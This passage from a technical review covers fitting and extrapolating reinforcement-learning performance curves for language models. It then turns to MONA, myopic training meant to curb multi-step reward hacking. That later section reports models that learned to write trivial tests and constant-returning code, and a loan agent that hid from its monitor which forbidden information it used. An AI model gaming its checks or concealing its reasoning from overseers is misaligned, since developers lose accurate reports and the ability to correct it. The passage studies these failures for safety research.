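The simplified model from which Cheng and colleagues derived the sigmoid also yields the straight line. In it, a language model first chooses a strategy for solving a problem and then carries it out. They assumed that there is only one training problem and that the model's skill at carrying out strategies has stopped improving, so only its choice of strategy still matters. If $u$ is the probability of choosing a strategy that works, and the penalty for drifting from the original model is very small, then

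$$\frac{du}{dC} \approx k\,[u(1-u)]^2$$

where $k$ is a constant and training time stands in for compute. One factor of $u(1-u)$ comes from the training signal, which is weak when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. The other comes from the way a model turns internal scores into probabilities: the same change in the scores moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

The solution is an S-shaped curve, but not exactly the sigmoid that developers fit. The paper proves that both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate it over a limited stretch of training, with an error that shrinks with the square of the range of $u$ covered. Halving that range cuts the maximum error to about a quarter.

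The size of that error is less clear. The main text puts it below 1% when $u$ rises by up to 30 percentage points, but an appendix gives larger upper bounds for a rise from 65% to 95%, about 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the straight line. The real errors may be smaller, but the sigmoid has the weaker guarantee in this example, where $u$ is approaching its maximum.

The derivation explains why a sigmoid can describe the middle of a run well, but it does not justify treating the fitted $A$ as the level training will finally reach. The proof explicitly allows the two to differ.

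The equation also implies that a fitted ceiling may be too low. If $u$ starts at 10%, the exponent of the sigmoid that locally matches the curve on the training problem itself is about 3.8 when the model has made half its gain, 2.3 at 90% and 1.2 at 99%. The last part of the gain therefore takes longer than a sigmoid with a constant exponent would predict, so a sigmoid fitted to the middle of the curve levels off too soon. In the 100,000-hour ScaleRL run, fitting the whole run instead of its first half lowered the exponent from 1.70 to 1.56 and raised the ceiling from 0.645 to 0.655. Both changes are in the direction the equation predicts, but the change in the ceiling is within the error margin.

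### Trying other curves

The sigmoid is one of many S-shaped curves. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team fitted several of them to the progress of AI agents working on 134 long tasks for up to 72 hours. The agents improved their work through feedback, without RL or any other change to their parameters, and the team recorded each agent's best score so far.

The sigmoid had the smallest error, 0.390 points on a 100-point scale. Three other S-curves had errors of 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404, while a straight line had an error of 0.717. Averaged over many tasks and long periods, progress was clearly S-shaped, but the four S-curves fit almost equally well.

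Curves that fit the data equally well can have different ceilings because they approach their ceilings at different speeds. The log-probit curve, one of the alternatives to the sigmoid, follows the cumulative normal distribution. If it has the same midpoint as a sigmoid with an exponent of 1.9, and the same slope there, it has 0.3% of the gain left at ten times the midpoint compute, compared with 1.2% for the sigmoid. A developer who fits both curves and gets similar ceilings has some evidence that the estimated ceiling does not depend on the choice of formula.

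*EdgeBench* also fitted the sigmoid to the first 6.5 hours and forecast scores up to 12 hours, with errors below one point for all five models. Like most of the RL tests, this forecast reached only about twice the fitted duration. The smoothness of the curve depended on averaging over tasks. Individual tasks had long plateaus, sudden jumps and setbacks, and the fit improved steadily as the team averaged over more of them.

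Another option is to forecast without assuming a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of many pretraining runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network forecast the model's accuracy on 66 tests for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert pretraining loss into accuracy, even though the curves used the true future loss. The network also put competing models in the right final order 76.6% of the time.

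The result concerns pretraining, and its logistic curves take loss as their input, while the RL sigmoid takes compute, so the errors do not transfer directly to RL. The result does suggest that using a single formula can be a real limitation when tests improve in different ways. An RL version would need records from many long runs, which are expensive to produce.

### Removing measurements

A developer can check a fitted ceiling using one finished run by refitting the curve without the last part of the data and seeing how much the ceiling changes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* did this for its theorem-proving model, removing the last 10%, 20% and 30% of the data in separate refits. Removing 30% lowered the fitted ceiling by 1.6%.

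The researchers also made 100 fits, each to a random half of the measurements. The fitted ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and the researchers treat smaller differences between methods with caution. Random halves still include measurements from the end of the run, so this second test measures how sensitive the fit is to noise, not how well it forecasts.

Both tests were easier because the paper's score was a count of problems solved at least once. That count can never fall, whereas held-out pass rate is noisier and can decline.

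Even with this smooth score, one of the paper's comparisons is close. The full method had a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, against 65.5% for a version without the component that judges the quality of invented problems. This 1.6-point gap is larger than 1.1 points, but it is about as large as the shift from removing the last 30% of the data, and neither test measures how much results would vary between repeated training runs. The full method's 7% advantage over ordinary RL is much more reliable. The paper sensibly relies mainly on the long runs and uses fitted ceilings as an additional measure.

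A *bootstrap* can put a range around a ceiling. The developer adds realistic random noise to the fitted curve, fits a new curve to the result, and repeats this hundreds of times. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used 500 repetitions to get 90% intervals for its small models. A wide interval is a clear reason to distrust the ceiling, but a narrow one is weaker evidence for trusting it, because the method assumes the sigmoid is the right curve and the recipe will stay stable.

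### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a ceiling

The thresholds below are rules of thumb for runs like those of Khatri and colleagues, where each measurement is based on 16,000 answers. A developer with noisier tests should use stricter thresholds.

1. Check that the run is stable. Reject the ceiling if the pass rate is falling or if truncation is climbing towards 10%. For an erratic run, report the highest observed score and label it as that.

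2. Calculate the share of the fitted gain that the model has already made. Below 50%, reject the ceiling. Between 50% and 90%, treat it as provisional. Above 90%, go on to the other checks.

3. See whether the ceiling or the midpoint is at the edge of the search range. If it is, widen the range and refit. Reject a ceiling that then moves a long way or reaches 1.0.

4. Remove the last 10%, 20% and 30% of the measurements and refit each time. Accept the ceiling only if it moves by less than about 0.02. If it rises steadily as data are added, the run has not yet shown where it will level off.

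5. Fit the curve to roughly the first 70% of the measurements, as Ding and colleagues did on average, and forecast the rest. Compare the result with two simpler forecasts, no further change and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If the sigmoid does not clearly beat both, the test provides no real support for its ceiling.

6. Refit with another S-curve, and with training steps in place of GPU-hours. Reject the ceiling if either change moves it by more than the difference the developer hopes to detect.

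7. Repeat at least one of the recipes with the same settings and the same amount of compute. A difference between two recipes should be larger than the difference between repeated runs, and for recipes like ScaleRL that means more than about 0.03.

8. Choose the fitting window, the search range and any rule for dropping outliers before comparing recipes, and use the same choices for all of them.

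If a fitted ceiling cannot be trusted, the developer can still compare the recipes at the compute they have reached and, for stable runs tested on familiar problems, forecast performance up to about twice that compute. To choose between recipes for a much longer run, the developer will have to train the slower one further.

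## Carrying a forecast to other models, tasks and measures of skill

Khatri and colleagues specify that their equation applies to a "fixed model and training data". A developer can meet this condition by training a large model for 8,000 GPU-hours and extending its curve to 16,000, but not by training a small model to the end and applying its curve to a large one. Pretraining researchers often forecast from small models to large ones, because their scaling laws relate models of different sizes. The RL sigmoid has no term for model size, pretraining or the choice of problems, so a new model or problem set needs a new fit.

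The condition on data can also matter within one long run, because extra compute goes into more passes through the same problems. The 100,000-GPU-hour run took 7,400 steps with 128 problems in each, or about 18 passes through the training set if the recipe had retired no problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested repetition by holding total training constant and shrinking the set of distinct problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted, meaning it learned its training problems at the expense of new ones. The run with the most repetition also had the fewest distinct problems, so either could have caused the overfitting. A curve fitted to the first 18 passes cannot show whether a hundredth would help, so a developer planning a run several times longer should probably collect more problems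 and fit the curve again.

### Larger models

The largest model Khatri and colleagues trained was Llama-4 Scout, which has 16 experts and uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Its fitted ceiling was 0.710, compared with 0.610 for the 8-billion-parameter model under the standard recipe and 0.645 with the larger batch. They report that Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute. This is consistent with the published parameters, which imply that if both models start at 0.30, Scout needs about 11,000 GPU-hours to reach the pass rate the smaller model reaches after 100,000.

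The comparison counts only RL compute and leaves out pretraining, which almost certainly took more compute for Scout. The two models also differ in design, so the gap between their ceilings does not measure the effect of size alone. The recipe stayed stable on both models and the sigmoid fitted both curves, but nobody could have predicted Scout's ceiling from the smaller model's curve.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tried to predict a large model from smaller ones. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each configuration three times. They measured test loss, $L$, which is one minus the pass rate on 500 held-out problems, and fitted

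$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is compute in FLOPs. The slope $k$ sets how fast the loss falls. It grows with model size but approaches a limit, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half of that limit when $N = N_0$. In the experiments, the slope increased much less beyond 32 billion parameters.

The slope predicted from the models of up to 32 billion parameters closely matched the slope measured for the 72-billion-parameter model. This is useful evidence, but the target was only 2.25 times as large as the biggest model in the fit. The equations include a formula for the slope but not for $E(N)$, which sets the level of the curve, so a developer would still need some measurements of the large model.

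The law cannot supply a ceiling either. Rewritten in terms of pass rate, it is

$$R = 1 - \frac{e^{E(N)}}{C^{\,k(N)}}$$

which is the power law from earlier with its ceiling fixed at 1. Every model would eventually solve every problem, though perhaps at an absurd cost. With a slope of 0.1, for example, halving the share of unsolved problems takes 1,024 times as much compute. The paper describes the slope as nearly constant during the rapid part of the improvement, and the law is best read as a description of that part.

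Model size can also produce a crossover. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first. The smaller model uses fewer FLOPs per token, so the same compute allows roughly 2.25 times as much training if the answers are equally long. A developer who compared the two only in short runs would have picked the smaller model.

The same form of law fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both the Llama and Qwen families. But the largest Llama model peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model. A developer can reasonably expect a new family to follow the same type of curve, but has to measure where that curve lies.

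### Predicting from pretraining

Pretraining loss is a more informative guide than model size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied this in chess, where small models take little compute to train and a program can check every move. The team pretrained models on human games, taught them to reason by writing out possible continuations, and then used RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. The main analysis covered 36 runs with four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and different amounts of pretraining.

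Most runs ended while the pass rate was still climbing, so the team fitted the log-linear law, written around a reference amount of compute:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the pass rate at a chosen amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Models with lower pretraining loss had a higher $R_{\text{ref}}$, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as $C_{\text{ref}}$ rose from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. The slope $b$ rose mainly with the number of pretraining tokens and only weakly with model size.

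This is consistent with the finding that Claude models with nearly identical pretraining loss had different capability scores. The chess experiments all used the same RL recipe, while a company changes its post-training from one model to the next.

The slope is also harder to transfer than it looks. If the true curve is a sigmoid and the model has made a share $s$ of its total gain, then

$$b \approx \ln(10)\,B\,(A - R_0)\,s(1 - s)$$

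The last factor is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.09 when the model has made 90% of its gain. Two models with equally good prospects can therefore have very different slopes if one is further along its curve. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest chess models had low slopes because they already solved nearly all of them.

To test the law on unfamiliar sizes, the team left out all runs of one size, refitted everything and predicted the missing runs:

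| Model size left out | Typical error in predicted pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.3 points |
| 50 million | 1.6 points |
| 200 million | 1.7 points |
| 680 million | 4.8 points |

Developers care most about the last row, because they want to predict the performance of a model larger than any they have trained. The error in that row is nearly three times as large as in the others, although the target was only 3.4 times the size of the next smaller model. The error is also larger than the 3.5-point difference that a bigger batch or longer answers made to ScaleRL's ceiling. Results from small models might help a developer choose which pretrained model to train with RL, but with an error this large they could not show which of two good recipes would work better on a large model.

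Only the 20-million-parameter runs went far enough to fit ceilings, so the link between pretraining loss and ceiling is untested at other sizes. The team found the same pattern in pass rate and slope outside chess, in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. They started RL from checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Because that experiment used one model size, it supports the role of pretraining but doesn't test the effect of model size.

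### Dividing a larger budget

Even with the same model and problems, the best recipe can change with the budget. The *IsoCompute Playbook* measured compute as the total number of attempts that the model generates:

$$C = P \times n \times M$$

Here $P$ is the number of problems in each batch, $n$ is the number of attempts at each problem and $M$ is the number of updates to the model. A developer who raises one of these has to lower another. With a million attempts to spend and 32 problems in each batch, the choice looks like this:

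| Attempts per problem | Attempts per update | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 3,906 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 488 |
| 512 | 16,384 | 61 |

The best number of attempts rises with the budget. It is small on a small budget, when the model needs the extra updates. This was found in experiments on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which took about 120,000 hours on H200 chips.

The team favours interference as the explanation, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. At the same compute, runs with 8 attempts per problem left more problems almost completely unsolved than runs with 128. More attempts seem to spread the improvement more evenly.

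If a developer tunes a recipe at a small budget, settles on 8 attempts and extrapolates the curve to a longer run, the forecast may be accurate even though the recipe should not be used for a run that long.

The point where the best number levels off varies:

- On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most about 6% of the time, it levelled off lower than on easy ones, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved.
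- With only 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, it levelled off at 256 attempts rather than 512, and 512 led to overfitting.
- On easy problems, the score for solving a problem four times out of four benefited from more attempts than the score for solving it at least once in four. On hard problems it was the other way round.

The number of problems per batch mattered less than the number of attempts. On easy problems, varying it changed the held-out score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts. On hard problems the figures were 2.2% and 3.1%, and the best division of the budget was harder to predict. The team suggests choosing the number of attempts to suit the budget, using the fewest problems per batch that keep training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

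Some settings did not transfer to different problems at all. Combining a penalty for drifting from the original model with a bonus for keeping the model's choices varied gave the best results on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones. A developer who screens recipes on easy problems to save time could therefore choose one that makes the real run unstable.

### Held-out problems and outside tests

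A forecast of pass rate on held-out training problems is useful only to the extent that other abilities improve with it. Khatri and colleagues found that the two generally rose together, but some small-batch runs kept improving on Polaris problems while stalling on outside benchmarks. Two recipes can therefore have the same held-out pass rate but different benchmark scores, so a developer can't use one conversion between them for every recipe.

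The warning signs of poor generalisation are not obvious either. The runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch did much better on outside tests. Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are, and some researchers use it to judge whether a run is still exploring. Khatri and colleagues say that larger batches, longer answers, larger models and fewer truncated attempts seem to help with generalisation, but they observed this in only a few runs and did not study it systematically.

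Forecasting the outside score directly is possible but noisier. The 2024 AIME test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, about as much as the gain in ceiling from a larger batch. Sampling many answers reduces the randomness in each problem's score but does not make the 30 problems more representative. It makes sense to fit the curve on a large held-out set and measure outside scores alongside it. If the outside scores flatten first, the fitted ceiling overstates the improvement the developer cares about.

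How much the improvement carries over also depends on the subject, so a ceiling estimated for mathematics does not apply to reasoning in general. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, RL on mathematics improved scores on four other mathematics tests, from grade-school problems to AIME. It barely changed scores on a programming test and a science test, and the larger models became worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues also found programming and planning harder to forecast than mathematics.

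The chess team scored the same answers by pass rate and by pass@16, the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. RL raised the pass rate throughout, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Using compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount for RL. If a product can try many answers and check them, a forecast based on pass rate may greatly overstate what a longer RL run will add.

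### Training on mathematics and programming together

Khatri and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of mathematics and programming problems and fitted a separate curve to each subject:

| Run and test | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only, mathematics test | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Both subjects, mathematics test | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
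| Both subjects, programming test | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

Later measurements stayed close to both forecasts. Adding programming lowered the fitted mathematics ceiling by 1.5 points, which is within the error margin, so the mixture may not have lowered the true ceiling.

The programming curve reaches its midpoint before the mathematics curve but approaches its ceiling more slowly because its exponent is lower. The model needs about 12,600 GPU-hours to make 90% of its programming gain and about 114,000 to make 99%, compared with about 8,500 and 27,000 for mathematics. A single curve fitted to the average score would hide this difference, and the average of two different sigmoids is not a sigmoid. A different mixture of the two subjects would also change each one's share of the compute, which would shift at least the midpoints. The team tested only one mixture and calls the results preliminary.

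### Agents that take many turns

An agent works in turns. It runs a command or a piece of code, sees the result and decides what to do next. Khatri and colleagues left training agents to future work, and later evidence gives reason for caution in applying their method to it unchanged.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four tasks: programming, database queries, calling software tools and crossing a grid of thin ice. They then varied how many turns the agent could take in the test. These are the programming results for the larger model, as the percentage of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts:

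| Turns allowed (share of the maximum of 10) | Before RL | After GRPO | After GRPO with varied turn limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| 50% | 51.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| 75% | 54.6 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| 100% | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

Ordinary RL raised the score by almost 10 points when the model had all ten turns, but lowered it by 11 points when the model had a quarter of them. For the recipe in the last column, the team drew a different turn limit for each group of attempts during training and told the model how many turns it had left. The two RL recipes score almost the same at the full limit but differ by 14 points at the tightest one, so comparing them only at ten turns would have missed the difference.

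The training seems to have improved the agents' ability to recover from mistakes more than their ability to avoid them. When the 4-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version faced the same situation in the programming task, the trained version took the better next step only 46.8% of the time, but 67.3% of the time just after an error. During training, the reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

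Zhu and colleagues did not fit curves against compute, so their results do not establish whether agent training follows a sigmoid. They do show that any such curve would depend on the turn limit. Before comparing recipes, a developer has to fix that limit at a value that matches how people will use the agent.

### Curves from within a session

The S-shaped curves in *EdgeBench* describe learning within a session, so they do not supply the missing evidence on agents. The agents' parameters never change, and what they learn goes into their working context and files. The ceilings of these curves therefore do not estimate what more RL would achieve. The curves are easy to mistake for evidence about RL because they have the same form as the RL sigmoid, apart from starting at zero, and the paper describes them as scaling laws of learning.

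Increasing Claude Opus 4.8's context from 200,000 tokens to a million, without any training, raised its average score by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 points after twelve.

The improvement within a session is a kind of real learning. On 17 tasks, the team gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour session or six separate two-hour sessions, and kept the best result. The continuous session scored 43.0 and the separate ones 36.1, so luck over repeated attempts cannot explain all of the improvement. The team also derived the S shape from a model in which each solved part of a task helps unlock neighbouring parts. The strategy-choice model that Cheng and colleagues used for RL leads to roughly the same curve through a very different mechanism. A good sigmoid fit is therefore weak evidence about what kind of learning produced the curve.

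Forecasting an RL run's performance on agent tasks would require scores from many checkpoints, each tested with the same session length. The standard *EdgeBench* test gives a model three 12-hour trials on each of 134 tasks, which takes 4,824 hours of agent time. The longest ScaleRL run had about 75 measurements, and testing that many checkpoints on EdgeBench would take more than 360,000 hours. Forecasts for long agent tasks will probably have to rely on shorter tests or far fewer checkpoints.

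## What process-based and myopic training change, and what is known of their cost

Agents trained on longer tasks get more opportunities to raise their scores in unintended ways, and outcome-based RL also reinforces early steps that only made the result look good. Some researchers therefore want to train very capable systems differently, even if the resulting system performs somewhat worse. What they know so far about the size of this performance loss comes from small experiments and theory.

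### Why some researchers want to avoid outcome-based RL

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step hacking. A chatbot that flatters the person rating its reply is hacking in a single step. Multi-step hacking takes at least two steps that would not have earned the reward separately. For example, a coding agent might write very easy tests and then write poor code that passes them.

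Multi-step hacking is harder to catch, because early steps can weaken the later evaluation or lead to situations that no overseer has seen before. The Google DeepMind team compares this with AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. But most real tasks have imperfect rewards, so overseers may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is excellent or exploits a flaw in the scoring.

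Multi-step hacking is also one proposed route to scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developers would reject and hides this from them. Outcome-based RL favours plans that score well, and some plans score better if the overseer misunderstands them. Penalising whatever a monitor catches may not help, because training then also favours misbehaviour the monitor misses.

### From the ordinary objective to MONA

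In ordinary RL, the model learns to choose the action $a_i$ at step $i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at that step, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the last step. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the rewards are summed, an action that earns nothing immediately can still be worth learning if it leads to high rewards later.

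Myopic optimisation drops the sum and maximises only $r(s_i, a_i)$, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0. This removes the training incentive to set up a later hack, but it also removes the incentive for honest preparation, such as reading a file before editing it.

MONA restores some foresight by adding a second reward:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is *non-myopic approval*, an overseer's estimate, made without observing what the action leads to, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To train a language model this way, the developer lets it carry out the task as usual, splits the record into single steps, and gives each step only its own reward. The developer can then train the model on these steps with a standard RL algorithm.

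In an example with invented numbers, a model writes either thorough or trivial tests, then writes code. An overseer who checks only whether the tests are correct gives both kinds a reward of 0.1. The code then gets a reward of 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with trivial ones. Ordinary RL trains the choice of tests on the total reward, which is 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains that choice only on the overseer's reward, which is 0.1 either way, so training favours neither.

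MONA therefore removes the pressure towards trivial tests but doesn't by itself create pressure towards thorough ones. That pressure has to come from an overseer who can see that thorough tests will be more useful and approves of them more.

Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with a causal diagram. Under MONA, the agent can gain by influencing its present situation and rewards, but not by influencing later ones. Since approval is one of the present rewards, the agent still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is.

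Between MONA and ordinary RL lies *M-step myopia*, in which an action also gets credit for rewards over the next few steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

Setting $M = 1$ gives MONA, and setting $M$ to cover the whole task with no approval term gives ordinary RL. (The paper's formula numbers the steps slightly differently.) $M$ sets a cutoff beyond which rewards have no direct influence, whereas a discount gradually reduces the weight of later rewards.

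A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more scope for hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that it won't happen, because a short-sighted agent can still carry out the first half of a hack if that half happens to look good on its own.

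### The test-writing experiment

The team's main experiment with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash on simple Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests from a description. A fixed copy of Gemini scored each test for validity and correctness, but did not score how much of the problem the tests covered. The model then wrote code and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length. The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

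Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. They trained it ten times with ordinary RL and ten times with MONA. Both methods used the same rewards, including the step-level score for the tests, and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the test-writing step.

After about 500 updates, ordinary RL had taught the model to cheat. On one problem that required sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. Its training reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned a lower training reward and did better on those tests.

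This is good evidence that step-level rewards alone don't prevent multi-step hacking, since ordinary RL had them too. But the design made cheating unusually attractive. The length penalty typically subtracted 0.2 to 1.0 points, which could be as much as the model earned by passing every test, so very short wrong code could score well. MONA's good behaviour was not guaranteed either, because ten copies of an easy test should also earn full marks for validity and correctness, and the model could have learned to write them for the first reward alone.

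The model could also hack the reward in a single step, by writing code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA does not protect against this, and the team relied on the length penalty to cancel out any gain in reward from it.

### The gridworld and the loan task

*Camera Dropbox* is a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole undetected. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. An agent that takes 10 moves to push in one box earns 0.90, while one that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes in 25 moves earns 1.75. The designers' intended reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

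This environment is simple enough to solve exactly, so the team could vary the horizon and the quality of the approval separately. They calculated an ideal approval score from a policy that behaves as intended, then added random noise to simulate a less perceptive overseer.

With perfect approval, an agent looking one step ahead behaved as intended, but agents blocked the camera more as their horizons grew longer. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed at the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it then hacked less than with very noisy approval.

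If the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could safely look further ahead. This suggests that the right horizon depends on how complicated the easiest hack is, which a developer usually won't know in advance.

The team also trained a neural network in this environment, starting from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior, so it did not work merely by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

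In a third experiment, which simulated loan approvals, an agent trained with ordinary RL learned to hide from a monitor that it was basing decisions on information it was supposed to ignore, while an agent trained with MONA did not. Another experiment, with bidding agents, was inconclusive because the expected collusion never became stable, even under ordinary RL.

### Six ways to produce the approval

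MONA's safety depends heavily on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and judges whether the step helps | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Misses good steps whose value the overseer cannot see |
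| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market, judges the step | May correctly predict a high reward without noticing that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Much like ordinary RL, except that the AI cannot learn to exploit what the simulator leaves out |
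| The AI finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary RL |

The team expects the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their language-model experiments. It is less demanding for the overseer than the first method, because judging a plan is usually easier than devising and carrying one out.

They also tested a method close to the fourth, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and the result became the approval for the first step. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its later behaviour, but it learned to influence the frozen copy instead, and multi-step hacking returned. Short-sighted training is therefore not enough to prevent this hacking if the approval depends on outcomes.

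### The cost that the MONA team expects

Farquhar and colleagues say MONA will earn less reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition", because ordinary RL maximises total reward and MONA does not. They expect it to miss strategies like AlphaGo's 37th move, which are good for reasons no overseer can foresee. They still think MONA could produce superhuman performance, and they present the lost performance as a trade for better evidence that an agent's actions are beneficial.

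In early 2025, the MONA team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. Those systems worked in relatively low-stakes settings, and developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. The team recommended trying more monitoring first, except when even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

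The experiments do not quantify how much performance MONA loses in general. In the test-writing task, MONA did better than ordinary RL on the intended reward, but the team had chosen tasks in which ordinary RL could cheat. On a task with a reliable checker and no useful hack, MONA has less to gain, and any weakness in the approval should reduce performance. The language-model tasks also had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about tasks with hundreds. Whether the safety benefit justifies any lost performance remains in dispute.

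### Two meanings of "process-based"

Researchers working on mathematical reasoning also use process-based rewards, usually to make training faster or more accurate. A reward for each step can mean very different things depending on its source, so their results may not show that a safer recipe can perform just as well.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, point out that the score for a step may represent its expected contribution to the final answer or only whether the step itself is correct. Scores of the first type are often estimates of outcomes. A common way to produce them is to let the model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it succeeds:

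$$V(s_k) = \frac{\text{correct solutions continued from step } k}{\text{all solutions continued from step } k}$$

*Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes AttnRL, a method that branches at steps that strongly influence the later text. It estimates a step's value as the fraction of continuations from that step that are correct, so a step with three correct continuations out of four has a value of 0.75. It then compares this value with the values at the start of the solution and at the previous branching point.

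MONA rules out this kind of estimate. In the test-writing task, code written after trivial tests usually passes them, so counting successes would give trivial tests a high value. Training would then reward writing trivial tests, which is the first step of the hack, and myopic training could not prevent it.

Other methods use outcomes less directly. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents PROGRS, in which a separate model estimates the chance of success after each step. PROGRS averages these estimates into one score for the whole attempt and adds it to the usual reward for a correct answer.

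Such scores can be too high for fluent mistakes, so PROGRS compares each wrong attempt with the other wrong attempts at the same problem. In one example, a neat but incorrect solution scored 0.736, while wrong attempts averaged 0.643, so the solution kept a bonus of only 0.093.

SPRO, from Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, needs no separate scoring model. It measures how much more likely the model has become to write the solution so far than it was before RL:

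$$\tilde R_t = \beta \sum_{j=0}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid s_j)}$$

The numerator is the current model's probability of writing token $a_j$, the denominator is the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the scale. SPRO compares this sum across attempts at the same token position and adds the difference to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The sum is zero when training begins because the two models are still identical, so training starts from the rewards for correct answers, and the step rewards then build on what the model has learned from them.

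Of these methods, the one Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* is the closest to MONA's approval. They checked the calculations in each attempt against a worked solution and rewarded the share that matched. These rewards do not depend on whether the model later reaches the right answer, although the last calculation in a worked solution will often be the answer itself. But each attempt received one combined score, so correct later steps still reinforced earlier ones.

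| Method | Basis of the step reward | Can later steps reinforce earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|
| AttnRL | Final answers reached from that step | Yes |
| PROGRS | Predicted success, combined with the final answer | Yes |
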